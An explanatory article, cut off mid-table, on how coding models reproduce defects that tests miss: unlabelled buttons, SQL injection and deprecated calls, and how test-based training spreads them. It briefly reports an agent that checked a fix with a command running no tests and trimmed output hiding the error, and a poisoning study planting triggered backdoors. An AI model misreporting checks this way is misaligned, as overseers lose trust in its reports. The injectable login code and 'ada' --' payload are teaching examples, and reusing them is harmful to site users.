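# How coding assistants reproduce defects that tests do not catch

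## What non-functional defects are and why tests miss them

A coding assistant is a product that writes or edits programs on request. The simplest ones complete a line in a text editor. The most independent, called coding agents, read a whole repository, edit its files and run commands. All of them use a code model, which is a language model that writes programs. Researchers mostly judge these models with tests, which run the generated program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the right answer. By that measure the models have become very good. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, puts the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited benchmark of work on whole repositories, at 97% in September 2026.

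A non-functional defect is a flaw in a program's security, accessibility, maintainability or speed that leaves its output correct. For example, a program can return the right results but let an unauthorized user into the database, or give a blind customer no way to tell what a button does. The name is misleading, because the page doesn't function for that customer, but it persists because it reflects a real difference in how people check software.

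### How a code model is made

In pretraining, developers collect a very large body of text, including public code, and adjust the model until it predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a narrower body of text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes this process for Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT models on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, after removing files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. This left 159 gigabytes. None of the filters checked whether the code was correct, safe or up to date. Next-token prediction doesn't correct for this, because a model trained to predict what programmers write also learns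 to predict the mistakes that many of them make.

Further fine-tuning on standalone functions that worked raised the share of test problems Codex solved on its first attempt from 28.8% to 37.7%. Current models usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs and training makes the ones that pass their tests more likely. Codex did not go through this stage, which Chen and colleagues mention only as a possible improvement.

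### What a unit test checks

A unit test calls one piece of a program with a fixed input and compares the result with a fixed answer. One of the problems that Chen and colleagues used wants a function that adds one to every number in a list; given 1, 2, 3 it has to return 2, 3, 4. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 such problems with 7.7 tests each on average. To score a model they generate $n$ programs per problem, count the number $c$ that pass all the tests, and compute

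$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right],$$

where the average runs over the problems. This is the chance that at least one of $k$ programs, picked at random from the $n$, passes. For $k=1$ it is just $c/n$. Whatever else is true of a program, the only thing about it that reaches the score is whether it adds one to $c$.

A test suite can miss an ordinary bug because it has too few tests. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) cites EvalPlus, which added tests to existing benchmarks and substantially changed the results. Adding more tests of the same kind solves that problem, but it does much less to catch non-functional defects, because code with those defects already gives the right answers.

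### A login page that passes

Take a small login page. Its submit button is this piece of HTML:

```html
<button type="submit"><svg><use href="#arrow"></use></svg></button>
```

and this Python function handles the form:

```python
@app.post("/login")
def login():
    name = request.form["name"]
    password = request.form["password"]
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT id FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
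        "' AND hash = crypt('" + password + "', hash)"
    ).fetchone()
    if row is None:
        return "Wrong name or password", 401
    session["user"] = row[0]
    session["since"] = datetime.utcnow().isoformat()
    return redirect("/home")
```

Suppose a login page comes with four tests. The first checks that the right name and password lead to the home page. The second and third check that the page refuses a wrong password and an unknown name. The fourth checks that an automated browser can fill in the form, click the only button and reach the home page. All four tests pass, although the page has three defects.

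A login button contains only an arrow icon. Sighted visitors can work out what it does, but screen readers rely on its accessible name, which the New Zealand Government's *Accessible names* explains is what identifies an element to assistive technologies. This button has none, so a screen reader can announce it only as "button", as in an example from the testing service Rocket Validator. Deque University's *Buttons must have discernible text* lists blind and deafblind people as those affected. W3C's test rule *Button has non-empty accessible name* ties the flaw to success criterion 4.1.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). That criterion is at Level A, the lowest of three levels, so a page with this button does not conform to WCAG at any level. The automatic checker axe-core has a rule that detects the flaw immediately, and adding `aria-label="Log in"` fixes it.

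The database query is worse. The function builds it by joining strings, so whatever a visitor types becomes part of the command. If someone types `ada' --` as the name, it closes the quotation early and turns the rest of the line, including the password condition, into a comment. The database then looks up Ada, and the page logs the visitor in as her. This harms the account holders and whoever runs the site. The flaw is called SQL injection, and it is number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of security flaw types that the American organisation MITRE maintains. Submitting that string, known as an injection payload, through the form reveals the flaw. Passing the name and password to the database separately from the command fixes it. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) shows Copilot suggesting a query with the same weakness for a Python login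 page.

The last defect is the use of `utcnow`, a deprecated API, meaning a library function that still works but that its maintainers advise against and may remove. Python's maintainers deprecated it in version 3.12 because it returns a time with no time zone attached, which other functions then treat as local time. Visitors notice nothing, but if someone later upgrades to a version of Python without the function, nobody will be able to log in. Python issues a warning, which the popular test runner pytest prints underneath a passing result. A single setting turns deprecation warnings into errors, so that tests that reach this line fail.

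### How the quality standard divides the ground

The usual terms for these distinctions come from ISO/IEC 25010, an international model of software quality. Its current edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), divides quality into nine characteristics. One is functional suitability, which means providing functions that "meet stated and implied needs" and includes functional correctness, or giving accurate results. Performance efficiency, a separate characteristic, covers the time and resources a program uses. The 2023 revision split accessibility into inclusivity and user assistance, both part of interaction capability.

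India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), carries the same text. It defines security as protecting data and defending against attack, and maintainability as the ease with which maintainers can modify the product. A note includes installing updates and upgrades in maintainability, so `utcnow` belongs under that characteristic. According to the standard, security affects both users and maintainers, while maintainability is the only one of the nine characteristics that affects maintainers alone, so users have little reason to complain when it is poor.

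A request for a login page implies that strangers should be kept out, so by the standard's wording the injectable query seems to fail on functional suitability too. Researchers use a narrower definition. Kadam, for instance, equates functional suitability at the level of source code with correctness, measures it with tests, and treats security, efficiency and maintainability separately. The narrower definition is useful for understanding what training on tests can improve, but it comes from how researchers measure code, not from the standard.

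Research attention is also uneven. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) sorted 109 studies of generated code by the ISO model. Security received 33.6% of the coverage, performance efficiency 23.3% and maintainability 17.2%. Accessibility does not appear as a separate category. Practitioners in the study's workshops cared most about maintainability and readability.

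### What the other checks can establish

A static analyser looks for known flaw patterns in code without running it. CodeQL, which Pearce and colleagues used, builds a graph of the program's structure and runs queries over it. Its Python suite checked 153 security properties at the time. CodeQL handles the login query well because the path from the form field to the database command is visible in the code. It does worse when the information it needs is not visible there. Pearce and colleagues found that it often could not work out the size of a memory buffer. They also had to judge by hand whether an upload handler accepted "dangerous" files, because what counts as dangerous depends on the application. Similarly, an analyser has no general rule for deciding which users should see an administrator's page. Analysers can also mark code as vulnerable when it is not.

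A clean report is therefore weak evidence of safety. Chen and colleagues' check of encryption settings flagged keys that were plainly too short and one cipher mode that experts reject, but they note that unflagged code was not necessarily secure. Results also depend on the tasks. Huang and colleagues ran three analysers over 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote to solve contest-style puzzles, and found hardly any security warnings. Such programs seldom use a database, so they offer little opportunity for database injection.

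Counts of warnings need equal care. In the same study, the style and error checker Pylint reported 6.40 issues per program on easy tasks and 9.55 on hard ones for OpenAI's o3 model. But the hard programs were about three times as long, and the rate per hundred lines of code fell from about 52 issues to about 26. Whether the code got worse therefore depends on whether issues are counted per program or per line. Failed programs distort the counts further, because an answer that leaves out half the work is short and looks tidy.

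Exploit tests attack the running program. If `ada' --` opens Ada's account, that proves the flaw can be exploited, whereas an analyser's warning leaves open whether an attacker could ever reach the flawed line. A failed attack shows only that this payload didn't work. Accessibility checkers have a different limit. The W3C rule requires that a button's name not be empty, so a button named "x" passes. Checking whether the name is meaningful to someone who hears it takes a person, or at least another kind of check.

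Still, machines can run every one of these checks. An unrewarded defect is one that a given training setup neither detects nor penalises, so the same defect can be unrewarded in one setup and not in another. If developers reward a model for passing the four login tests, all three flaws go unrewarded. If they add the injection payload, the model loses its reward for the injectable query but still not for the button. BaxBench, a benchmark that Kadam reviews, already runs exploits automatically against generated server programs. Even an ordinary test may catch the injectable query if it includes a user called O'Brien, because the apostrophe breaks the joined query and produces an error.

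### Where the concern comes from

Concern about these defects emerged in the summer of 2021, with models that are now long obsolete. GitHub had released a preview of Copilot in June. Pearce and colleagues wrote 89 short, unfinished programs, each designed to invite one particular weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. Most of the weaknesses came from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. Of the 1,689 usable programs that resulted, about 40% were vulnerable. For the three unfinished programs built around SQL injection, 33 of 57 completions were vulnerable.

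Later papers often quote the 40% figure, but it does not estimate how often everyday code is insecure, because every scenario offered a chance to introduce a weakness. Pearce and colleagues also looked only for the one weakness that each scenario targeted, and did not check whether the programs worked. Some of the vulnerable programs would presumably have failed a functional test as well.

A smaller experiment in the same paper may be more telling. Pearce and colleagues took one database function and varied the surrounding prompt. In the original version, 6 of 25 completions were vulnerable to SQL injection. When the file contained a safely written query elsewhere, none of 18 were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when that query was unsafe. The samples are small, but no other change to the prompt had nearly as large an effect. Copilot also protected passwords with MD5, a method that was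 once respectable but has long been unsafe. The researchers attributed this to old, unmaintained code in the training data.

Chen and colleagues had reported a related pattern a month earlier. They gave Codex a programming problem preceded by three solved examples, which were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with errors such as an off-by-one count. Codex wrote worse code after the flawed examples, and an instruction to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Larger models wrote more correct code overall, but the gap between their results after correct and flawed examples was wider. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) gives the natural explanation that buggy code in public sources is likely to precede more buggy code, so a better predictor reproduces the bugs more faithfully. Chen and colleagues thought it unlikely that the flawed examples had merely confused the model, since GitHub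 holds plenty of similar code.

The planted bugs were functional, the kind that tests catch. The paper predicted that insecure code would lead to insecure completions in the same way, but its direct evidence on security was thinner. When asked for encryption keys and ciphers, Codex often chose plainly unsafe settings, with no clear trend by model size. The SQL experiment by Pearce and colleagues fits the prediction, but it covered only one function and one weakness. *Security Weaknesses of Copilot Generated Code in GitHub* (2023) went further, warning that vulnerable generated code could itself become training data and start "a vicious cycle".

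## How models learn outdated and flawed patterns from public code

Deprecated calls are the easiest of these defects to trace from training data to model output. The old function and its replacement both have exact names, so a program can count them in public code and in the code a model writes. Release notes also give the date the old function was deprecated. Injectable queries and unlabelled buttons can be written in many ways, which makes the same comparison much harder. The best evidence on how models learn flawed patterns therefore concerns deprecated calls like the login page's `utcnow`.

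### From frequency to probability

In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of a file and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the programmer actually wrote. To reduce this loss, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the same token would be slightly more likely after the same text.

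*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In August 2019 its maintainers deprecated the function `torch.gels` in favour of `torch.lstsq`, and in June 2021 they deprecated `torch.lstsq` in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Code that followed the official advice in 2020 was therefore outdated a year later. A model completing such code has to choose between `lstsq` and `linalg` after `torch.`.

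Suppose, with invented numbers, that a corpus has 1,000 places where this choice arises in similar surroundings, and that 900 of them use the old call. If $p$ is the model's probability for the old call, these places contribute a loss of

$$L(p) = -900\log p - 100\log(1-p).$$

Every old example pushes $p$ up and every new one pushes it down. The pushes cancel where $900/p = 100/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$. In general,

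$$p = \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{old}}+n_{\text{new}}},$$

so the share of a pattern in the corpus becomes its probability in a completion. The loss has no term for which call is newer or better. If the assistant then samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, it writes the old call nine times in ten. If it always takes the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding, it writes the old call every time.

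Real corpora seldom repeat a context exactly, so a model generalises from similar code, using clues such as imports, variable names and neighbouring calls. How likely it is to suggest an outdated call therefore depends on how common that call is in code that resembles the current file, which can be very different from how common it is overall.

A model that learns to predict the sentences in the deprecation notice may become able to answer a question about `torch.lstsq`. But the corpus still contains the 900 old lines, and predicting them still lowers the loss. Even if the notice counted as one more example of the new call, $p$ would only fall from 0.900 to 0.899. It would take more than 800 such examples to make the new call more likely than the old one. Programmers are also slow to replace the old calls. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding by McDonnell and colleagues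 that only 22% of deprecated calls are ever replaced. If the notice appears after the training data ends, it has no effect on the weights.

This is a simplification, since models can carry some knowledge over from prose to code, and developers train them further after pretraining. Researchers can still test it by checking whether models produce the old call most often in contexts where programmers used to write it.

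### How often models suggest deprecated calls

Wang and colleagues tested this on seven models that are now old, ranging from CodeGen with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5. From the documentation and change logs of eight Python libraries, they collected 145 pairs of a deprecated function and its replacement. They searched public repositories for functions that called either one, and found 9,022 outdated functions and 19,103 current ones. They cut each function off just before the line with the call and asked the models to continue the resulting 28,125 prompts.

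Most completions used neither function of the pair. Depending on the model, only 9% to 23% used one or the other, and the deprecated usage rate covers just these:

$$\text{DUR} = \frac{N_{\text{deprecated}}}{N_{\text{deprecated}} + N_{\text{replacement}}}.$$

The models chose the deprecated call 70% to 90% of the time when the surrounding function was outdated, and 9% to 18% of the time when it was current. The overall rate, between 25% and 38%, depends heavily on the mix of prompts. About a third of them came from outdated functions, so a model that always repeated the original programmer's choice would have scored near 30%.

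The 9% to 18% is arguably the more worrying result, since nothing in those functions required the old version. It is also the study's closest measure of how much old public code alone influences the models. The 70% to 90% is harder to call a mistake, because someone extending a program that runs on PyTorch 1.8 may need the old call, and a code completion tool is supposed to match the existing code.

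The models had learned both the deprecated functions and their replacements, and the surrounding code influenced which they were more likely to use. Wang and colleagues showed this with the six models whose token probabilities they could read. For each prompt, they calculated the log-probability of the deprecated name and of its replacement by adding up the log-probabilities that the model assigned to each name's successive tokens. They then compared the two across all prompts. In all six models, the deprecated name was significantly more likely after code from outdated functions, and the replacement was significantly more likely after code from current ones.

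A model can't use the surrounding code to choose between a deprecated call and its replacement when that code is the same for both. Some deprecations change how programmers write the code around the call, which helps the model predict the right one. Others only move a function to a new place in the library, as PyTorch did with much of its linear algebra in version 1.9, so the code leading up to the old and new calls looks the same. Wang and colleagues measured this similarity by collecting the variable and function names around the old and new calls and dividing the number of shared names by the total number of names. In NumPy the similarity was 0.056 and the deprecated usage rate was below 20%. In PyTorch the similarity was 0.126 and the rate was 50% to 70%.

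The pattern holds only loosely across the eight libraries. Seaborn, a plotting library, had the lowest similarity but a rate of 20% to 60%. Transformers had by far the highest similarity, 0.672, and a rate of 40% to 100%, but it supplied only 163 of the prompts. `torch.lstsq` is also an imperfect example of a simple move, because the new function takes its two main arguments in the opposite order, so changing only the name breaks the program.

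There are two more reasons to be cautious about the cause. The outdated and current prompts came from different functions by different programmers, so they differed in much more than the age of the code. Wang and colleagues also could not inspect the training data of models such as CodeLlama and GPT-3.5, so they used public repositories as a stand-in. The SQL experiment by Pearce and colleagues was better controlled because it changed only one neighbouring query. Its results pointed in the same direction, but its sample was tiny.

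Wang and colleagues also tried two repairs that don't change the model. Both need a list of deprecated functions and their replacements, and take effect when a completion contains one of the deprecated functions. REPLACEAPI deletes the old name and everything after it, inserts the new name, and lets the model finish the line. INSERTPROMPT adds a comment telling the model to use the replacement, then has the model generate the line again.

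They tested REPLACEAPI and INSERTPROMPT on cases where a model had used a deprecated call inside a current function. REPLACEAPI got the new function into at least 85% of the completions for every model it could run on. The rest of the line often differed from the programmer's, with exact matches in only 31% to 48% of cases, and the model sometimes made the new name wrong by adding to it. INSERTPROMPT worked in 26% of cases for the smallest model and 97% for GPT-3.5. Unlike REPLACEAPI, it also works on models that users can reach only through a company's servers, where they cannot change the decoding.

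### Scoring the same programs twice

Wang and colleagues did not run these completions, so their figures don't show how many working programs rely on deprecated calls. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, address this with a benchmark, VersiBCB. Each task lists the installed libraries and their exact versions, and the generated program has to pass its tests in that environment. The benchmark is used to score programs on 82 tasks that ask for new code and 82 that ask the model to migrate existing code between sets of library versions. Each program is scored twice, once allowing deprecated calls that still work (the lenient score) and once rejecting programs that use them (the strict score).

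The base model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which is small and old by the standards of 2026. Wu and colleagues compared it with three ways of adapting it to the environment. Retrieval puts documentation and examples for the installed versions into the prompt. Memory loads stored internal states of the model, computed earlier from patterns that suit the environment. The mixture of experts adds small trained modules for particular groups of library versions and picks among them for each request. The paper gives percentages, but with 82 tasks it is easier to see what happened from the number of programs that passed:

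| Method | New code, lenient | New code, strict | Migration, lenient | Migration, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25 | 18 | 53 | 35 |
| Retrieval | 23 | 20 | 55 | 36 |
| Memory | 27 | 19 | 61 | 37 |
| Mixture of experts | 26 | 22 | 66 | 41 |

In these results, the gap on migration is 29.27 percentage points for memory and 23.17 for retrieval. On new code, it is 9.76 points for memory and 3.66 for retrieval. The 29.27-point gap means that 24 of the 61 migrated programs that passed with memory used a deprecated call, and the 3.66-point gap means that 3 of the 23 new programs that passed with retrieval did. The eightfold difference between those two gaps doesn't show how much better retrieval is than memory at avoiding deprecated calls, because they come from different tasks.

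The kind of task affects the gap between the lenient and strict scores more than the method does. Even for the base model, the gap grows from 8.54 points on new code to 21.95 on migration, probably because the model starts a migration from a working program, and a deprecated call can stay there without failing a test. Retrieval's smaller gap on new code is only partly an improvement. Compared with the base model, just two more programs passed the strict score, and two fewer passed the lenient one.

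Wu and colleagues establish that tests alone overstate how well a model keeps up with changes in libraries. In migration, about a third or more of the passing programs relied on calls that the libraries' maintainers advise against, whichever method the model used.

### Newer models and access to documentation

A notice has far more effect in the prompt than in the training data, but it may still not be enough. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023. The models' training data ended before then. Given only a short description of the change, the models made at least some use of the updated function in 75% of cases, and 43% of those programs ran. With the full documentation in the prompt, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. For deprecated functions, the effect of the notice alone varied widely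 between models. One CodeLlama model used the recommended replacement 16% of the time, and GPT-4o mini used it 89% of the time.

Outdated patterns explain only some of these failures. When a model ignored the update despite having documentation and being asked to check its own work, it used only the old function in 16% of cases and left out what the update required in 42%.

The models in that study were all old by the time it appeared. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. It separated functions that stayed the same across the tested library versions from those that maintainers had added, changed or removed. GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on the stable functions and 86.1% on the changing ones, and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 89.3% and 82.4%. The drop was largest for the most recent library versions. Larger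 models in the Qwen3.5 family scored higher throughout, but their scores dropped in the same way.

Telling the models which version the project used did not help. This fits the account of training given above, because a corpus mixes code for many versions, rarely with labels, so models have little basis for linking a version number to the code written for it. Adding a description of the missing function raised scores by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues treat this as evidence that documentation helps, but some of the gain must come from telling the model what the missing line was supposed to do.

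In the same test, when models chose a wrong function, it was almost never one that existed only in another version of the library. Most wrong answers were either other functions from the requested version or names that had never existed in any version. Models confused versions mainly in the arguments. When asked to recall a function's full list of parameters, they gave ones from another version in roughly 6% to 14% of cases. These results don't measure how often models use deprecated functions, because a deprecated function that the documentation still lists counts as existing, and choosing it would be an ordinary wrong answer.

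Cipollone and colleagues gave the models no tools, whereas a coding agent can open the documentation or inspect the installed library. They argue that this access helps less than one might expect, because an agent looks something up only when it has some sign of a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs gives no such sign. The argument is plausible, but they did not test agents.

*Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) describes a problem Microsoft met while preparing a new command-line tool for starting SharePoint projects, which was to replace a generator that developers had used for years. An agent asked to start a project wrote the old command from memory. It did so even when the instructions named the new tool, apparently because it took the name for a loose description of the old one. Microsoft's explanation is that the old tool had ten years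 of tutorials and repositories, while the new one had about six months of material. The article gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Documentation that agents don't have to look for seems to help a great deal. *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026), from the developers of the web framework Next.js, tested agents on 21 tasks with and without a file that bundles the framework's documentation. In March 2026, the file raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 71% to 100% and that of GPT 5.3 Codex from 86% to 100%. The test was small, was written by the framework's own developers, and measured whether tasks succeeded, not whether the code used deprecated calls. Next.js also describes the success rate with the file as adding tasks that passed with the documentation to those that passed without it, so a task that got worse would presumably not lower the rate.

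An agent could also read the library's source code. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) note that most retrieval systems search only the project's own files, so the model has to rely on its pretraining to use outside libraries. Their system instead retrieves source code from the installed version of the library. They tested it by running programs for 316 tasks under older and newer library versions, and report that it did better than retrieving official documentation.

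All of this assumes that the documentation is current. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested Claude Code on projects with outdated instructions. In one case, the instructions named a test folder that no longer existed. In 19 of 40 runs with the Sonnet model, the agent first checked its bug fix with a command that ran no tests, and it shortened the output in a way that hid the error. The agents still fixed the bug in nearly every run, so the outdated instructions mostly led to extra work and a false check.

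### Security flaws and other defects

Other defects are much harder to trace from corpus to completion, although public code certainly contains them. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code. One of them, a corpus audit, found 19,944 files whose later versions fix known vulnerabilities. The problem is one of timing, as with deprecated calls, because the corpus kept copies from before the fixes. Models can therefore learn from vulnerable files, but the count doesn't measure how much they do, and most lines in a vulnerable file are usually harmless.

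In a comparison reported by He and colleagues, Copilot was given prompts from code with known vulnerabilities and reproduced the vulnerable version more often than the fixed one. We would expect this if the model had learned the flaws from public code. But the code before a flawed line comes from the same programmer as the flaw and may lead a model to repeat it, even if the model had never seen that file.

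He and colleagues sort the reported links between training data and output into 12 groups. Of the 101 links they count, 61 concern correctness. Ten papers connect vulnerable training code with vulnerable output. One paper connects poorly structured training code with poorly structured output, and it measured only the output. None of the review's eight kinds of quality problem covers accessibility, so the argument about the unlabelled button rests mostly on analogy. As He and colleagues point out, the counts don't measure how strong an effect is.

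To show that flawed data causes flawed output, researchers have to train models that differ only in their data, and few have done so. Fourteen papers in the review link incorrect or obsolete training code to incorrect output, but He and colleagues describe only three that changed the data and measured the effect. In the best-controlled study, researchers kept the model's design, the amount of training and the rest of the data fixed, and removing programs that did not compile made the output more correct. In another, removing code with syntax errors lowered the share of invalid programs from 7.13% to 6.68%, a real but small effect. Both filters target defects that a compiler or parser catches anyway.

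In the controlled security experiment that the review describes, researchers attacked a model by adding malicious hardware designs with a hidden trigger to its training data. The model later reproduced the malicious part when the trigger appeared. This shows that a model can learn a planted flaw, but ordinary insecure code has no trigger and is mixed with plenty of safe code. *Taught by the Flawed* (2025) tested something closer to the ordinary case by training one model on a public dataset and another on the same dataset after a static analyser had removed insecure code. The filtered model's output was marginally more secure, but both models wrote so little correct code that this is only weak evidence that filtering helps.

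Surveys sometimes put the causal claim more strongly than this evidence allows. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), for instance, identifies pretraining data as the root cause of insecure output. That may be right, given how directly the loss rewards common patterns. But some findings don't fit the idea that models simply copy the average quality of their data. In one study that He and colleagues review, generated code handled errors and bad input at least as well as human code in 94.2% of the cases that annotators judged. Codex also wrote comments with social biases like those of GPT-3, the general language model it came from, although the GitHub comments that researchers inspected did not show the same associations. A flaw in the output can therefore come from a part of the training data that researchers did not inspect.

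The obvious experiment for deprecated calls would be to remove them from a training corpus and retrain the model. Wang and colleagues considered such cleaning impractical as a remedy because developers would have to rebuild the corpus and retrain the model after every new deprecation.

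## What a test-based reward changes and what it leaves alone

How often a pretrained model produces each kind of defect depends heavily on the code it learned from. Developers then train the model further by rewarding programs that pass tests. This reward can change how often the model produces a defect even if none of the tests detect it.

### Filtering programs by their tests

The simplest way to train on test results is to have the model write many programs, throw away the ones that fail, and train on the rest. Bayes' rule gives the share of the remaining programs that have the defect:

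$$P(\text{defect}\mid\text{pass}) = P(\text{defect})\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{defect})}{P(\text{pass})}.$$

The defect becomes more common if programs with it pass more often than the average program, and less common if they pass less often. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose a model writes 100 login pages and 40 of them have the injectable query:

| Pass rate with the defect | Pass rate without it | Defective pages that pass | All pages that pass | Share with the defect |
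|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| 60% | 45% | 24 | 51 | 47% |
| 40% | 60% | 16 | 52 | 31% |

If injectable pages pass the tests as often as other pages, the defect rate stays at 40%. It rises to 47% if they pass somewhat more often and falls to 31% if they pass less often.

Small differences add up if developers repeat the process. This is easiest to see with odds, meaning the number of defective programs divided by the number of sound ones. Each round multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two pass rates. With pass rates of 60% and 45%, the odds start at 40/60 and the ratio is 4/3, so after five rounds they are

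$$\frac{2}{3}\times\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^5 \approx 2.81,$$

which means that about 74% of the programs are injectable. With pass rates of 40% and 60%, five rounds bring the share down to 8%.

The calculation assumes that each new model writes sound and defective programs in the same proportions as its training set, and that the pass rates never change. Neither assumption holds in real training. Once a model passes nearly every test, for instance, both pass rates are close to 100%, so selection almost stops.

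The same rule applies to any acceptance filter. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studies models trained on their own output. Its version of the rule replaces the pass rate with the chance that a compiler, a quality check or a reviewer accepts a given program.

### From filtering to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the probability of each program a little at a time instead of discarding the failures. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of programs for the same task, and the tests give each one a reward $r_i$, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The training program then computes an advantage for each,

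$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. It makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A safe login page and an injectable one that both pass have exactly the same advantage, so the comparison within the group gives the model no reason to prefer the safe one. If every program in the group passes, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

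Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive what happens to any trait that the reward does not target. Let $s$ be 1 for a program with the defect and 0 for one without it, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which one update multiplies a program's probability. The change in the defect rate $T$ is then

$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s).$$

This is a form of the Price equation, which George Price devised in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The defect becomes more common whenever an update happens to favour the programs that have it. Filtering is a special case in which $\omega$ is $1/P(\text{pass})$ for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. The covariance is then $P(\text{defect}\mid\text{pass}) - P(\text{defect})$, which is the 7-point rise from 40% to 47% in the table.

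An unrewarded defect spreads most directly when it correlates with passing. Soubki and colleagues tested this on multiple-choice arithmetic with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. Each prompt included an answer that someone had supposedly suggested, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was right. They trained three copies of the model at each level of suggestion accuracy. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, five of the nine copies ended up following almost every suggestion, even wrong ones. When the suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among the four options, no copy developed this habit.

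The equation closely matched the measured changes. It explains a change between two saved versions of a model but does not predict the next change, because the covariance depends on what the model currently writes, which shifts with each update. The four copies that did not pick up the habit also show how much chance matters.

A test-based reward can also change the rate of defects that tests do not catch, because a model uses the same weights for every task. An update that helps it pass tests on one task also changes the code it writes for others. For example, a model that gets better at tracking where data comes from may use that skill to write safer queries, even though no test rewarded it for doing so.

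The remaining possibility is drift, in which the more common of two equally rewarded habits crowds out the other. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by a research group, gives a simple model of it. Let $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ be the probabilities of two behaviours that both earn the top reward $r^*$, while a third behaviour earns less. Under the standard update, averaged over all possible samples,

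$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b} = (r^*-\bar r)(\pi_a-\pi_b).$$

If $a$ starts out more common, the right-hand side is positive as long as the model sometimes fails, and $a$ keeps gaining on $b$ because the size of each push depends on how often the model tries a behaviour as well as on how well that behaviour does. Equal pass rates therefore don't keep a defect at its original frequency in this mathematical model, although they do under filtering. A deprecated call that appears in 90% of a model's working programs becomes more common still, while one that appears in only 10% becomes rarer.

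Training on small samples also makes the result depend partly on chance. When Geodesic started the two behaviours at equal probability, different runs ended with very different mixtures, depending on which behaviour the model happened to try early on. The post stresses that these toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way. A real model doesn't have a separate adjustable number for each habit. Still, the idea fits the conclusion in *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours learned in pretraining.

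### Why a flaw may help or hurt a program's chances

Safe code often does more than unsafe code, and the extra code can cause failures. For example, a login page that refuses passwords shorter than eight characters fails a test whose account has the password `pw`, while a page without that check passes. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), which also rewards models for security, notes that most security fixes add code, such as extra conditions or error handling. It therefore lets programs grow by up to half without losing reward.

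Deprecated calls may have a similar advantage. A model that has seen `torch.lstsq` far more often than its replacement is more likely to put the old function's arguments in the right order. But if the tests run with a version of the library that no longer has the old function, every program that calls it fails, and the reward strongly discourages the defect.

Ordinary tests can also catch a security flaw by accident. For example, the apostrophe in the name of a test user called O'Brien breaks the injectable query. Slow programs fail if the tests have a strict time limit. The label on the login button makes no difference to any of the four tests described earlier, so labelled and unlabelled pages should pass about equally often. The label would matter if the automated browser looked for a button named "Log in" instead of clicking the only button on the page.

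The same defect can therefore become more common under one test suite and less common under another, and only measurements can settle which happens.

### Measurements before and after training on tests

Few experiments measure code quality before and after training on tests alone. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report the most direct one in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They rewarded models both for passing tests and for writing code in which a static analyser found no flaws. They also trained models on the tests alone to see what each reward contributed.

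The experiments used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and three sets of tasks. SafeSQL has 85 test tasks that involve database queries, and its analyser checks for SQL injection. SecCodePLT+ has 164 tasks that cover 17 types of security flaw. APPS+ has 519 algorithm puzzles, and its quality check is MyPy, a tool that finds missing or inconsistent type annotations in Python. In the table below, "clean" means that the analyser found nothing. The last column gives the share of passing programs that were clean.

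| Tasks | Model size | Passed tests, before → after | Clean, before → after | Clean among those that passed, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41% → 78% | 54% → 5% | 49% → 3% |
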